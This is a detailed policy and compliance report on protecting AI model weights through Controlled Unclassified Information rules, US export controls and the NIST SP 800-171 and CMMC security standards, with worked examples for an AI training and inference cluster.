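# Protecting AI Model Weights Without Classifying Them: Controlled Unclassified Information and Export Controls

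## What lies between public and classified information

Model weights are the numbers an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. The companies that build the most advanced models mostly keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the output. The United States government has an interest in who else obtains the weights, because a model that can write good software or answer chemistry questions can also help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

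Classification, with its levels of Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, is the strictest protection that American law gives information. Two less strict sets of rules apply to material that is neither classified nor public. The Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) program covers sensitive information that the federal government holds or that others hold on its behalf. Export controls restrict who may receive certain goods, software and technology, mainly abroad but sometimes within the United States.

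### Why a copy of the weights is the model

An AI model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. Developers first design the arrangement of those operations, called the architecture. They then train the model by feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts the weights, which determine how much each operation counts. Before training, the model's output is meaningless. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created an export control for model weights, attributes most of a model's value to training. Architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, but the weights of an advanced model come only from months of training on thousands of specialised chips.

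RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and newer models have long since exceeded both figures. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids these costs and does not need the training data or the underlying research. RAND found that the thief would still need only two things, computing power to run the model and the model's architecture. It put the cost of computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The architecture is a far smaller piece of information than the weights, which an engineer could memorise and take out of the company, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

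Holding the weights also differs from using the model as a customer. A customer sends questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can log them, refuse them or close the account. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines, where none of those controls apply. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, and the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that these safeguards are easier to remove for someone who has the weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* adds that an adversary could study the weights to build a competing system.

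Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice for some time, and it cannot disable the copy remotely. Stolen chips are limited in number and each can work in only one place, whereas anyone who has the weights can duplicate them with ordinary equipment and send them anywhere. Even if the police seize one server, they cannot show that it held the last copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned from this that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do. Leaks have already happened, though with less dangerous models. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

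Advanced models run to terabytes, and RAND expected their size to make bulk copying easier to detect or block. A stolen copy also loses value as better models are published. The Bureau's 2025 rule excluded any unpublished model weaker than the best published one, on the ground that nobody has a reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download. Protection therefore has to last only about as long as the model's lead, which may be much shorter than the decades for which governments keep some secrets. Protecting the weights serves no purpose once they are public.

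### What classification brings, and why someone might want less

President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 lets an authorised official classify information if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The information must also be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. To see classified material, a person must sign a non-disclosure agreement, need the material for a particular job, and hold a security clearance, which the government grants if it decides after a background investigation that it can trust the person with secrets. The work takes place in rooms and on networks that the government has accredited, and a company that wants to hold classified material must pass a review that covers foreign ownership. Leaks can be punished by up to ten years in prison for many offences under the Espionage Act, and by life imprisonment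 or death for the gravest cases of passing defence secrets to a foreign power.

Nearly every classification requirement is difficult to apply to a commercial model. Clearances take time and money, and the government grants them only to citizens, with rare and limited exceptions. Foreign nationals make up what Just Security calls a substantial portion of the American AI workforce in key technical fields. Customers also expect to reach the model online at any hour. RAND observed that this limits how far a developer can isolate the weights, and isolation is much of what a classified network provides. American developers may also need to keep copies of the weights at foreign sites to serve customers abroad well. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that need in 2025 and treated it as a national security matter in its own right, because the country's lead in AI depends partly on selling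 AI.

A developer might accept stricter rules than it would choose for itself but still find the rules for classified information unworkable. An official might want to keep the weights from foreign intelligence services without shutting down the business that produces them. Both would look for less restrictive rules.

### Two lighter instruments

Federal agencies used to protect sensitive but unclassified material under more than a hundred labels and local practices, of which "For Official Use Only" was the best known. Executive Order 13556 of 2010 replaced them with a single program, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), supervised by the National Archives. The program covers information that an agency holds, or that an outside body holds for an agency, if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits its protection. The harm that information could do in the wrong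 hands does not by itself bring it into the program. Whether a company's own weights can meet the legal test is a separate question. A contract usually sets out an outside body's duties, which include meeting the security requirements in SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Export control requires no such tie and protects an item because of what it is and who might receive it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President to regulate exports and directs that this happen primarily through the Commerce Department, according to a summary by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets their scope, the regulations cover, with some exclusions, every item in the United States and every item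 of American origin anywhere in the world. Privately owned items are covered, but published information and software are not.

Most items that fall within the EAR, however, need no licence for most destinations. When an item does need one, the reason is usually an entry on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN), or the buyer or intended use. In January 2025 BIS added an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) records that Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule containing the entry and would not enforce it in the meantime. The entry stayed in the regulations until an interim final rule removed it on 19 November 2026. Gayed (2026) reported the repeal to investors in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule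 (91 FR 74970)*.

The table sets the two instruments beside classification.

| | Classification | CUI | Export control under the EAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers it** | An official's finding that disclosure would damage national security, for information the government owns, produces or controls | A law, regulation or government-wide policy that calls for or permits protection, for information held by or for the government | The item's technical description, together with its destination, recipient and use |
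| **Whom it binds** | People and companies with authorised access; the criminal law reaches others too | Federal agencies, and outside bodies through contracts and similar agreements | Anyone who exports the item or releases it to a foreign person |
| **What security it demands** | Accredited rooms, networks and storage | NIST SP 800-171 on most outside systems | No general standard; a licence or an exemption from licensing can carry security conditions |
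| **How it screens people** | Background investigation and clearance, normally for citizens only, plus a need to know | A lawful government purpose for access; no clearance; some markings exclude foreigners | Citizenship and immigration status, and checks against lists of restricted parties; no background investigation |
| **What the penalty is** | Loss of clearance; prison, in the gravest cases for life, or death | Loss of contracts and liability for false claims; no general crime of mishandling CUI | Civil fines even without intent; for wilful violations, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |

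The largest practical difference between CUI and export control is in the row on security. A contractor with CUI on its systems must put a list of security measures in place, even if no foreigner ever comes near those systems. An exporter is subject to a prohibition and must work out for itself how to comply. According to Just Security, universities, national laboratories and defence firms usually do so with a technology control plan, an internal programme that combines staff screening and training with physical and digital access controls and regular audits. These plans can be thorough or thin, and the regulations set no general minimum.

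### Deemed exports and foreign persons

Export controls can apply to people inside an AI company, as well as at the border, through the idea of a deemed export. Under Part 734, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has legally exported it to that person's country. Letting someone inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology counts as a release, and so does describing the technology in conversation. Sharing a password or decryption key requires the same authorisation as sharing the technology, if the person sharing it knows that an unauthorised release will follow.

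The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so whether it covered model weights depended on how they were categorized. Weights are neither source code nor quite a program, and in 2025 BIS listed them as technology, which brought them within the rule. The same document waived the licence requirement for people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a group of allied countries, so the rule would have affected few engineers at the leading American developers.

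The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a United States citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected individual under immigration law. According to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, protected individuals include refugees and people with asylum, while students, visiting researchers and business travellers count as foreign. Foreign governments, international organisations, and companies neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there are also foreign persons. On that wording, a foreign firm's American-incorporated subsidiary is not a foreign person, although its employees may be.

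For someone with ties to several foreign countries, the most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines their nationality for export control purposes. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen would ordinarily count as Canadian. If the person's status is unclear, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* guidance provides for a ruling on which country the person has stronger ties to, taking into account family, finances, profession and employment.

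The treatment of permanent residents shows how much the deemed export rule differs from a security clearance. A developer may give controlled technology to a new green card holder without a licence or an investigation, even if that person is still a citizen of the country the control targets. The same person ordinarily could not get a clearance. The rule also does not apply to a US citizen with heavy debts and a friend in a foreign intelligence service, who would worry a clearance investigator. Nationality is a crude guide to who might steal something, and the regulations leave employers to decide whether to trust everyone the rule does not restrict.

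Under Part 734, sending unclassified technology or software abroad, or storing it there, is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it throughout and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A foreign person who can access only the encrypted file has not legally received the technology or software. These rules help a developer that keeps backups overseas, but they help much less with a deployed model, because servers normally have to decrypt the weights to run it.

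The other limit is that protecting a model's weights does not control what people can learn by using the model. Someone who questions a model through a chat window sees its answers but not its weights, and the 2025 rule placed no new restriction on this kind of access. Those answers may contain controlled technology. Just Security describes tests by the Law Reform Institute in which models from four American developers each produced information, in at least one category of weapon or equipment, that probably fell under the separate controls on defence articles. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards.

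Neither CUI rules nor export controls require the background investigation that is central to the classified system. How much protection model weights can have without clearances depends partly on whether the rules legally apply to privately trained weights, and partly on which thieves the required security would stop.

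## Deciding whether model weights are Controlled Unclassified Information

A company's own model on its own servers normally falls outside the CUI program, because the company does not hold the weights for the government. Weights held by an agency or its contractors can qualify as CUI, although no CUI category mentions AI.

### The legal test

President Obama's order, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 13556* (2010), set the program's limits. The National Archives supplied the definitions six years later in Part 2002 of title 32 of the federal regulations, which appears in the government's online edition, the eCFR, as *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016). Under these two documents, an official who wants to designate a set of weights has to settle three questions:

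1. Did the government create the weights or does it possess them, or did someone else create or possess them for the government?
2. Does a law, regulation or government-wide policy require or permit agencies to protect this kind of information?
3. Which category in the CUI Registry, the National Archives' public list, covers it?

A Department of Defense decision chart starts one step earlier, with the question of whether the information meets the standard for classification, because classified information cannot also be CUI.

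Most commercial models' weights are not Controlled Unclassified Information because of who holds them and for whom. Part 2002 does not cover information that an organisation outside the executive branch keeps in its own systems, unless it came from an agency or someone created or held it for one. A company acts "on behalf of an agency" only if it processes, stores or transmits federal information and that work is more than incidental to supplying a product or service. Selling software to an agency does not turn the seller's own files into government information.

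An agency also needs legal authority to designate model weights as Controlled Unclassified Information. A statute is enough if it exempts that type of information from disclosure or lets the agency choose whether to release it. An agency head's general power to assess risks and run the agency is not enough, so an official cannot designate a model's weights solely because they believe the model could help someone build a weapon.

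The program was designed to be narrow. An audit by the National Security Archive, a group that campaigns for open government, found 28 different and uncoordinated policies for restricting unclassified material (*New Obama Order Standardizes and Limits Pseudo-Secrets*, 2010). Obama's order limited agencies to approved categories. It also told officials to leave information undesignated if they had significant doubt about whether it qualified. That instruction could decide a close case involving something as new as model weights.

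### Handling rules and access

How an agency must handle CUI depends on the law behind the category. Some laws require protection without specifying how, and the information they cover is CUI Basic, which is subject to one uniform set of controls. Other laws include their own handling rules, and the information they cover is CUI Specified. Those rules may be stricter than the Basic controls or just different, so Specified does not rank above Basic the way Secret ranks above Confidential. The Basic controls apply to anything the Specified rules don't cover.

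Part 2002 requires at least "moderate" confidentiality protection for CUI Basic, the middle of three levels, and an agency that shares CUI Basic with a company cannot require more unless their agreement provides for it. On a company's own systems, the moderate level normally means following NIST SP 800-171. An agency that wanted a contractor to guard weights against a foreign intelligence service might therefore need to negotiate stricter terms.

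Before sharing CUI, the holder has to mark it. The full banner is CUI//CATEGORY//DISSEMINATION, according to training slides from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2021), which runs the program for the National Archives. CUI Basic needs only the first part, at the top of the page. A file of weights has no pages, but it must still be marked because Part 2002 counts electronic data and its metadata as a document. Whoever designates the weights as CUI must also tell recipients about their status, and could do so in a contract or a covering note.

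A person may receive CUI without a clearance if their access furthers a "lawful Government purpose", meaning an activity that the government authorises or recognises as within its own legal powers or those of bodies such as state police forces. The holder must reasonably expect that the recipient is authorised and has a basic understanding of how to handle the material. Part 2002 favours sharing and directs agencies to restrict access only as far as necessary.

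The National Archives' *CUI Registry* defines a fixed set of limited dissemination controls that agencies can use to narrow access. FED ONLY limits information to federal employees and military personnel, and FEDCON adds contractors who need it for their contracts. NOFORN excludes foreign governments, foreign organisations and anyone who is not a US citizen. It therefore bars green card holders, whom the deemed export rule treats like citizens, so an AI contractor could comply fully with export law and still have to take engineers off a project.

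DL ONLY limits access to people or organisations on an attached list. It is the closest of the controls to the need-to-know rule for classified material. Only the agency that designated the information can apply these controls, so a contractor who thinks a set of weights should be NOFORN has to ask that agency.

### The closest categories in the registry

A March 2026 copy of the National Archives' list of CUI categories has 126 entries, none of which names AI or model weights. As of June 2026, the latest entry in the *CUI Registry* change log dated from September 2022, nearly three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The last new category in the log, Operations Security, dated from April 2020.

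A set of weights can still fall under a category that someone wrote with other material in mind. These are the nearest candidates:

| Category | What it covers | Basic or Specified | Weights that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Export Controlled** | Information that export law restricts | Either, depending on the law | Weights that an export control list describes |
| **Controlled Technical Information** | Technical information with a military or space application that is already subject to limits on access or release | Specified | Weights of a model built for a weapon or a satellite |
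| **General Proprietary Business Information** | Trade secrets, product research and other company information | Either, depending on the law | Weights that a company gives an agency in confidence |
| **Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information** | Sensitive nuclear information below the level of classification | Either, depending on the law | Weights of a model trained on such information |
| **Information Systems Vulnerability Information** | Information that could lead to harm to computer systems if left unprotected | Basic | Weights of a model trained on an agency's security flaws |

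Export Controlled was the CUI category that best fit advanced weights while ECCN 4E091 was in the regulations. An agency that held matching weights could have cited a regulation that described them directly, even after the Commerce Department stopped enforcing it. Now that the entry is gone, the weights of a general-purpose model have to fall under some other export rule or a different CUI category. But an export listing could never make weights CUI by itself, because a company can own export-controlled technology without holding any of it for the government.

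The National Archives' *CUI Category* page lists data sets, executable code and source code among its examples of Controlled Technical Information, so whether weights are data or software matters less here than in export law. It is harder to decide what counts as a military application. The page's other examples, such as engineering drawings and technical orders, suggest that the category covers information about particular military equipment. A broader reading would include any capable general-purpose model, since armed forces can use one for planning and analysis, but the instruction to leave doubtful cases undesignated favours the narrower reading.

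Proprietary business information is the CUI category that fits a commercial model most easily. The National Archives' *CUI Category* description lists trade secrets, product research and development, and the designs of existing and future products. The category mainly protects a company against careless handling by the government. For example, under a notice in the Department of Defense's *General Proprietary Business Information* entry, recipients may use a company's material only for evaluation or under an agreement with that company.

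Whether the nuclear and vulnerability categories apply depends on what went into a model. A model that can answer questions about reactors may have learned the answers from textbooks rather than from protected nuclear information. To use the vulnerability category, an official would need a legal authority that covered the weights, because a category description cannot extend the law behind it. This holds even though the National Archives' *CUI Category* page describes vulnerability information broadly enough to suggest that it covers any model that is good at hacking. Nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act classifies falls outside the CUI program.

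### Five cases

Part 2002 was not written for AI models, so each case depends on how its general wording applies. Weights trained at a national laboratory usually have the necessary link to the government, because contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories and any model they train as part of that work is created for an agency. The Department of Energy's *CUI Registry* directive adopts the common list of categories, so whether the weights are CUI depends on the model's subject matter. A model trained on sensitive data about nuclear facilities could be CUI. A weather model trained on public data probably fits no category, and the laboratory could treat its weights as ordinary unclassified information. If the laboratory runs its computers on the department's behalf, Part 2002 treats them as federal systems, and the department can require more of them than of a contractor's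 private network.

A model that a contractor fine-tunes on CUI is a harder case. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. Suppose an agency hires a company to adapt a model using thousands of maintenance reports that are CUI. The company creates the adapted weights for the government, but it is debatable whether they contain the reports' information. Part 2002 defines "re-use" as incorporating, restating or paraphrasing CUI in a new document. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, which supports treating the weights as a new document that incorporates the old ones. But much of the training data cannot be recovered from the weights, and a model that had learned only the reports' style would disclose nothing sensitive.

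The cautious course is to protect the adapted weights as CUI until the agency decides otherwise. Making an adapted copy does not turn the original model into CUI. If the contractor stores its changes as a separate, smaller set of weights, it may need to protect only those. Using the reports to improve a product for other customers would probably be misuse of CUI, since access has to serve a lawful government purpose.

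When an agency licenses a commercial model, whether the weights can be CUI depends on where the copy is held. If officials use the model over the internet, the weights stay on the developer's servers and remain the developer's private information. Officials' questions and the model's answers may contain CUI, which the developer's system must then safeguard appropriately, but this does not change the status of the weights. If the developer installs a copy on the agency's computers, the government possesses that copy. The agency could then designate it as CUI, either as proprietary business information or as procurement information, for which the Department of Defense's *General Procurement and Acquisition* examples include technical data that a contractor has marked as proprietary. An identical copy at the developer's data centre would still not be CUI.

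The same reasoning applies when a developer lets the government test a model before release. Testers who only send it questions never receive the weights. Their findings are government information and could be CUI, particularly if they describe security flaws or the company's trade secrets. If the developer hands over the weights, the agency can designate its copy as proprietary, and the agency and any contractor it brings in must then protect that copy. The developer takes on no new duties for the copy it keeps. The label would not by itself let the agency refuse a public-records request for its copy, because under the 2010 order designation alone has no bearing on disclosure laws. The agency would need an exemption in those laws, such as the one for trade secrets.

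The last case is a private company that trains a frontier model for its own business and keeps it on its own servers. Such companies hold most of the weights that a foreign government would want to steal, and the exclusion for privately held information covers those weights. The company may have other federal contracts, but only the information it holds for the government comes into the program through them. The model may be subject to export controls, which could give agencies a legal reason to protect their own copies, but this does not mean that the company holds its copy for the government.

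Model weights held by a company can be CUI if an agency pays the company to build the model for it or hires the company to store weights the agency owns. Otherwise, the company can follow the CUI security requirements voluntarily, but it should not label its weights CUI because, under Part 2002, marking information as CUI when it does not qualify is misuse. Some statutes directly bind private holders of sensitive information, independently of the CUI program.

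### What a new category would change

An agency that wanted a category for model weights would need to base it on a legal authority. Its senior CUI official would submit the law, regulation or policy to the National Archives, which would consult other agencies and publish the category in the registry. Under the 2010 order, the Archives cannot refuse information that meets the legal requirement, but it can resolve overlaps between categories and choose the markings. An agency that disagrees with the Archives can appeal to the President. The General Services Administration also tells its own staff that a new category needs a corresponding authority that provides for the protection (GSA, 2024).

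That authority could come from a regulation or government-wide policy instead of Congress, if the body issuing it had the power to do so. The Archives has also added categories provisionally as a stopgap, including nine in September 2018. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page for one of these, Operations Security Information, cites only a provisional approval, while other pages cite a law. An administration that wanted common rules for weights held by the government could ask for a similar provisional category.

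A CUI category for model weights would give agencies and their contractors a single label and, if the underlying authority set out its own controls, stricter handling than CUI Basic. It would not cover a developer's own copy, because the order limits the categories to information in the executive branch and the exclusion in Part 2002 applies to every category. The government would need a contract with the developer, or a law that bound the developer directly, to control that copy.

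Agencies can mark model weights as Controlled Unclassified Information without a new category if the weights fit an existing one. The registry lists kinds of information, not the individual files that agencies designate, so it would not show whether any agency has done this.

### The contracting rule of 2025 and 2026

As of 8 June 2026, Part 2002 still contained the test described here. The main change under way was to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing. JD Supra's *New GSA Guidance on Protecting CUI in Contractor Systems* dates the first proposal to 15 January 2025, when the Defense Department, GSA and NASA set out to apply CUI requirements more uniformly across federal contracts. The FAR Council, which maintains the rulebook, published a heavily revised version on 23 June 2026, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Start Spreading the News*.

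Under the revised proposal, the agency would identify the CUI in each contract on a standard form, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. *CMMC Update* (Snodgrass, 2026) quotes a passage from the proposal under which contractors would have to safeguard only the CUI identified on that form. An AI company could then see before signing whether an agency regarded any weights as CUI, and could price the work accordingly or turn it down. The proposal would not bring the company's unrelated models into the program. A purchasing rule also would not ordinarily govern a voluntary testing agreement under which the government buys nothing.

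The form may work less well for weights that do not exist when the parties sign. An agency might list its maintenance reports but overlook the model that a contractor will later train on them. Kyzer (2026), in *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved*, argued that contractors still did not know what they had to protect or who was responsible for identifying it. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked the council for objective signs of "clear evidence" that information is probably unmarked or wrongly marked CUI. A contractor with a newly fine-tuned model would also have trouble recognizing such evidence, since the weights do not show whether the training data included sensitive text.

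The rule was close to completion but not yet final on 7 October 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*). It would also require contractors to report breaches within 72 hours.

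## Securing weights to the CUI standard and proving it

A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires defence contractors that hold CUI weights to follow NIST SP 800-171 and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Defense Department checks their compliance through a separate program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

### What NIST SP 800-171 requires

Revision 2 of the standard has 110 requirements in 14 families. Most are one sentence long and describe a result, such as limiting access to authorised users. The company decides how to achieve it. None mentions AI, but they apply to a file of weights as they do to any other CUI.

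| Family | Requirements | What it means for weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Access control** | 22 | Only approved people, programs and devices can open the files |
| **Awareness and training** | 3 | Staff learn the security risks of their jobs and the signs of an insider threat |
| **Audit and accountability** | 9 | Logs show who did what |
| **Configuration management** | 9 | Servers run an approved setup with unneeded functions switched off |
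| **Identification and authentication** | 11 | People, programs and devices prove who or what they are |
| **Incident response** | 3 | The company has a tested plan for a theft and reports one if it happens |
| **Maintenance** | 6 | The company supervises repairs and wipes equipment that leaves the site |
| **Media protection** | 9 | Drives that hold weights stay locked up, and staff wipe them before reuse |
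| **Personnel security** | 2 | The company screens people before giving them access and removes access when they leave |
| **Physical protection** | 6 | Locks, visitor escorts and entry records |
| **Risk assessment** | 3 | Regular scans for weaknesses, followed by repairs |
| **Security assessment** | 4 | The company tests its own measures and keeps a written security plan |
| **System and communications protection** | 16 | Network barriers, encryption and control of encryption keys |
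| **System and information integrity** | 7 | Software updates, malware protection and monitoring for attacks |

The personnel family is the shortest. A company must screen people before giving them access to CUI, but Revision 2 does not specify how to screen them or what would disqualify someone.

NIST published Revision 3 on 14 May 2024 and withdrew Revision 2 the same day. Revision 3 has 97 requirements in 17 families, including new families for planning, buying systems and services, and supply chain risk, according to Petronella Technology Group's *NIST SP 800-171 Rev 3 Explained*. Having fewer requirements than Revision 2 does not make it easier to meet, because NIST combined many of the old requirements into longer ones with several parts. NIST also made the wording more specific to clarify what an assessor should examine.

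Revision 3 leaves some values blank for an agency to fill in, such as how long an account can go unused before the company must disable it. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Final Version of NIST SP 800-171 Revision 3* counts 49 of these blanks. Revision 2 often required a company to do something "periodically" and let it decide how often. The Defense Department published its own values in April 2025, which suggests it plans to adopt Revision 3 eventually.

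Defence contracts still require Revision 2. The Defense Department fixed its contract clause at that version in May 2024, shortly before NIST withdrew it, and the CMMC regulation names it too. Published guides are not always right about this. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives Revision 3 as the standard for contractors with CUI. The General Services Administration did choose Revision 3 for the guide it issued to its contractors in January 2026, so an AI company that works for both agencies may have to meet both versions.

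### Enhanced requirements against state attackers

NIST wrote SP 800-172 for CUI that a foreign state might make a sustained effort to steal. The February 2021 edition adds 35 requirements to those in SP 800-171. These apply to a company only if an agency puts them in a contract, which it would normally do for a critical programme or an especially valuable asset.

Several of the additions would suit model weights. A company would have to run a security operations centre around the clock, search its network for intruders, and hire or train people to attempt break-ins. Only devices the company owned or issued could connect. It would also have to isolate sensitive systems from the rest of its network.

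The Defense Department selected 24 of the 35 enhanced requirements in NIST SP 800-172 for the highest level of CMMC. It left out a requirement that two people approve critical operations, and another for stricter personnel screening that continues after hiring. Both are relevant to weights because, without them, an administrator with broad access might be able to copy a model alone. An agency that wanted them for a particular model would have to negotiate them separately.

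### Applying the standard to an AI cluster

Suppose the contractor in the earlier maintenance-report example treats its adapted weights as CUI. It trains the model on a cluster of specialised chips, then runs it on inference servers to answer users' questions.

The contractor first draws the system boundary, which determines what an assessor will examine. The boundary includes every machine that processes, stores or transmits the weights, and the tools that protect those machines, such as the login service and the log server. Other equipment stays outside only if a physical or logical barrier separates it from the CUI. On a research cluster where every team shares one file system and one job scheduler, the boundary could take in the whole cluster. Setting aside some racks with their own storage, accounts and network is usually simpler. The contractor describes the arrangement in a system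 security plan, and an assessor cannot complete the assessment unless that plan is up to date.

Programs read the weights in a cluster far more often than people do, and the access requirements cover both. A training job needs to read and change the files, while an inference server only needs to read them. A researcher who starts a training job may not need to open them at all, so the contractor can give the job its own account and let the researcher see only the progress measurements. People who log in over the network need multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a hardware key. The network must also block any connection the contractor has not approved, which makes it harder for an intruder to send the files out.

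The contractor would encrypt the weights on disk and whenever they move between sites, and has to use encryption products validated under the government's FIPS 140 standard. An accredited laboratory tests the specific software or hardware, and NIST then certifies it. A product without a certificate doesn't qualify, even if it runs a well-regarded algorithm.

Traffic between chips is harder to protect because training moves enormous amounts of data and encryption can slow the network. Revision 2 allows physical safeguards in place of encryption for data in transit, so a locked room with protected cabling may be enough. It also does not require the weights to be encrypted while they are in the chips' memory.

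Logs have to show which individual took each action, so engineers cannot share an administrator account. For weights, the most useful entries record who opened, copied or moved the files and how much data left the system. The contractor must review the logs and compare entries from different machines. It also has to keep people from altering the logs, and should let only a few administrators manage them, so that someone who copied the weights cannot easily erase the evidence.

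A training cluster regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. A long run can produce hundreds of them, and a late checkpoint is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Each one needs the same protection as the final weights. If an engineer copies a checkpoint to a laptop, the laptop comes inside the boundary. The contractor should delete checkpoints it no longer needs, and it must wipe or destroy failed drives before returning them to the manufacturer.

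If the contractor rents storage or chips, the defence clause requires the cloud service to meet the FedRAMP Moderate baseline or an equivalent. FedRAMP is the program that approves cloud services for federal use. Each approval covers only the services listed in it, so a provider's approval may include ordinary storage but not the newest AI chips. The contractor remains responsible for its own part of the setup, including who has accounts and who holds the encryption keys.

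Inference servers are the most exposed part of the system because they have to accept questions from outside. Revision 2 requires the contractor to put any part of the service that the public can reach on a separate section of the network. The same layout makes sense for a service with a limited set of users. A gateway passes questions to the servers that hold the weights and returns only the answers. Each server, or group of servers for a large model, loads a full copy of the weights, so expanding the service adds copies that the contractor has to protect.

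### Proof under CMMC

CMMC has three levels, and the level a contractor must meet depends on what information it handles. The table shows the program's design before the Defense Department suspended part of it in July 2026.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Federal contract information, which is non-public but less sensitive than CUI | 15 basic measures | The contractor |
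| **2** | CUI | All 110 in SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The contractor or an accredited outside firm, depending on the contract |
| **3** | CUI in high-priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers | Level 2 plus 24 from SP 800-172 | The Defense Department |

A contractor that holds CUI weights for the department needs at least Level 2. According to CSIS, an outside assessor reads the contractor's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests some of the security measures. In a self-assessment, the contractor applies the same scoring rules to itself. Draft policies and working papers do not count as evidence in either kind of assessment.

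eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* starts from 110 points. The assessor subtracts 5 points for an unmet requirement if its absence could lead to serious exploitation of the network or theft of CUI, 3 points if the effect would be specific and confined, and 1 point if it would be limited or indirect. Forty-four of the requirements can carry the full 5-point deduction, so scores can fall far below zero, to minus 203 for a company with a security plan and nothing else.

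A company can get partial credit in only two cases. It loses 3 points instead of 5 if only its remote and privileged users have multi-factor authentication, or if it encrypts CUI with a product that lacks FIPS validation.

A contractor with a few gaps can obtain conditional status for up to 180 days while it fixes them. It must list the gaps in a plan of action and milestones and meet three conditions, including a score of at least 80 percent of the maximum, or 88 points, according to the regulation as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*. Each deferred requirement must also be worth only 1 point, except for encryption that is in use but not validated.

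The remaining condition is that the plan may not include any of the six requirements listed in TrustedSec's *CMMC Conditional Status*. These cover connections to outside systems, publicly posted information, visitor escorts, physical access logs, the management of physical access, and the system security plan. Together, the conditions allow a contractor to defer 46 of the 110 requirements, plus the one on validated encryption.

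Suppose the fine-tuning contractor meets every requirement except these three:

| Gap in the cluster | Requirement | Points lost | Can the contractor defer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint store uses encryption that lacks FIPS validation | 3.13.11 | 3 | Yes, under the encryption exception |
| Every researcher's account can read the weights, though few researchers need to | 3.1.5 | 3 | No |
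| Nobody receives an alert if logging fails on the inference servers | 3.3.4 | 1 | Yes |

The contractor loses 7 points and scores 103, well above the 88-point minimum. It still cannot get conditional status, because the researchers' excess access is worth 3 points and the regulation does not allow the contractor to defer that gap. If it removes the extra access before the assessment, its score rises to 106, and it can defer the other two gaps. It then has 180 days to replace the encryption product and set up the alert. If the checkpoint store had no encryption, the deduction for that gap would be 5 points and the contractor could not defer it.

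The point values suit an ordinary company network better than an AI cluster. A contractor loses only 1 point for failing to control where CUI can flow and 1 point for failing to protect CUI at rest, and it may defer both requirements. Yet these are among the most important measures for a model whose main danger is that someone copies it out of the building. A contractor could reach 88 without either, although gaps that serious would probably cause it to fail other requirements too.

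Some requirements may also be impossible to apply as written to unusual hardware. The scoring rules let an assessor treat such a requirement as met if the security plan describes a lasting exception and what the company has done to reduce the risk. Alternatively, the department's chief information officer can rule that a different measure is equally effective. An AI contractor whose chip network cannot run validated encryption would do well to ask for a ruling before the assessment.

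Level 3 is much stricter. A contractor needs the full 110 points from an outside Level 2 assessment before the department will begin a Level 3 assessment. Each of the 24 additional requirements is worth 1 point. TrustedSec lists some of them, including the security operations centre and the incident response team, as measures a contractor cannot defer.

### The timetable and the 2026 suspension

The Defense Department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases over three years under its program rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (Federal Register, 2024). Phase I began on 10 November 2025, when contracts started to require a CMMC status that companies could obtain by assessing themselves. Phase II would have required outside assessment for many contracts involving CUI from 10 November 2026. Level 3 assessments were to follow in November 2027, and the program was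 to cover all relevant contracts from November 2028.

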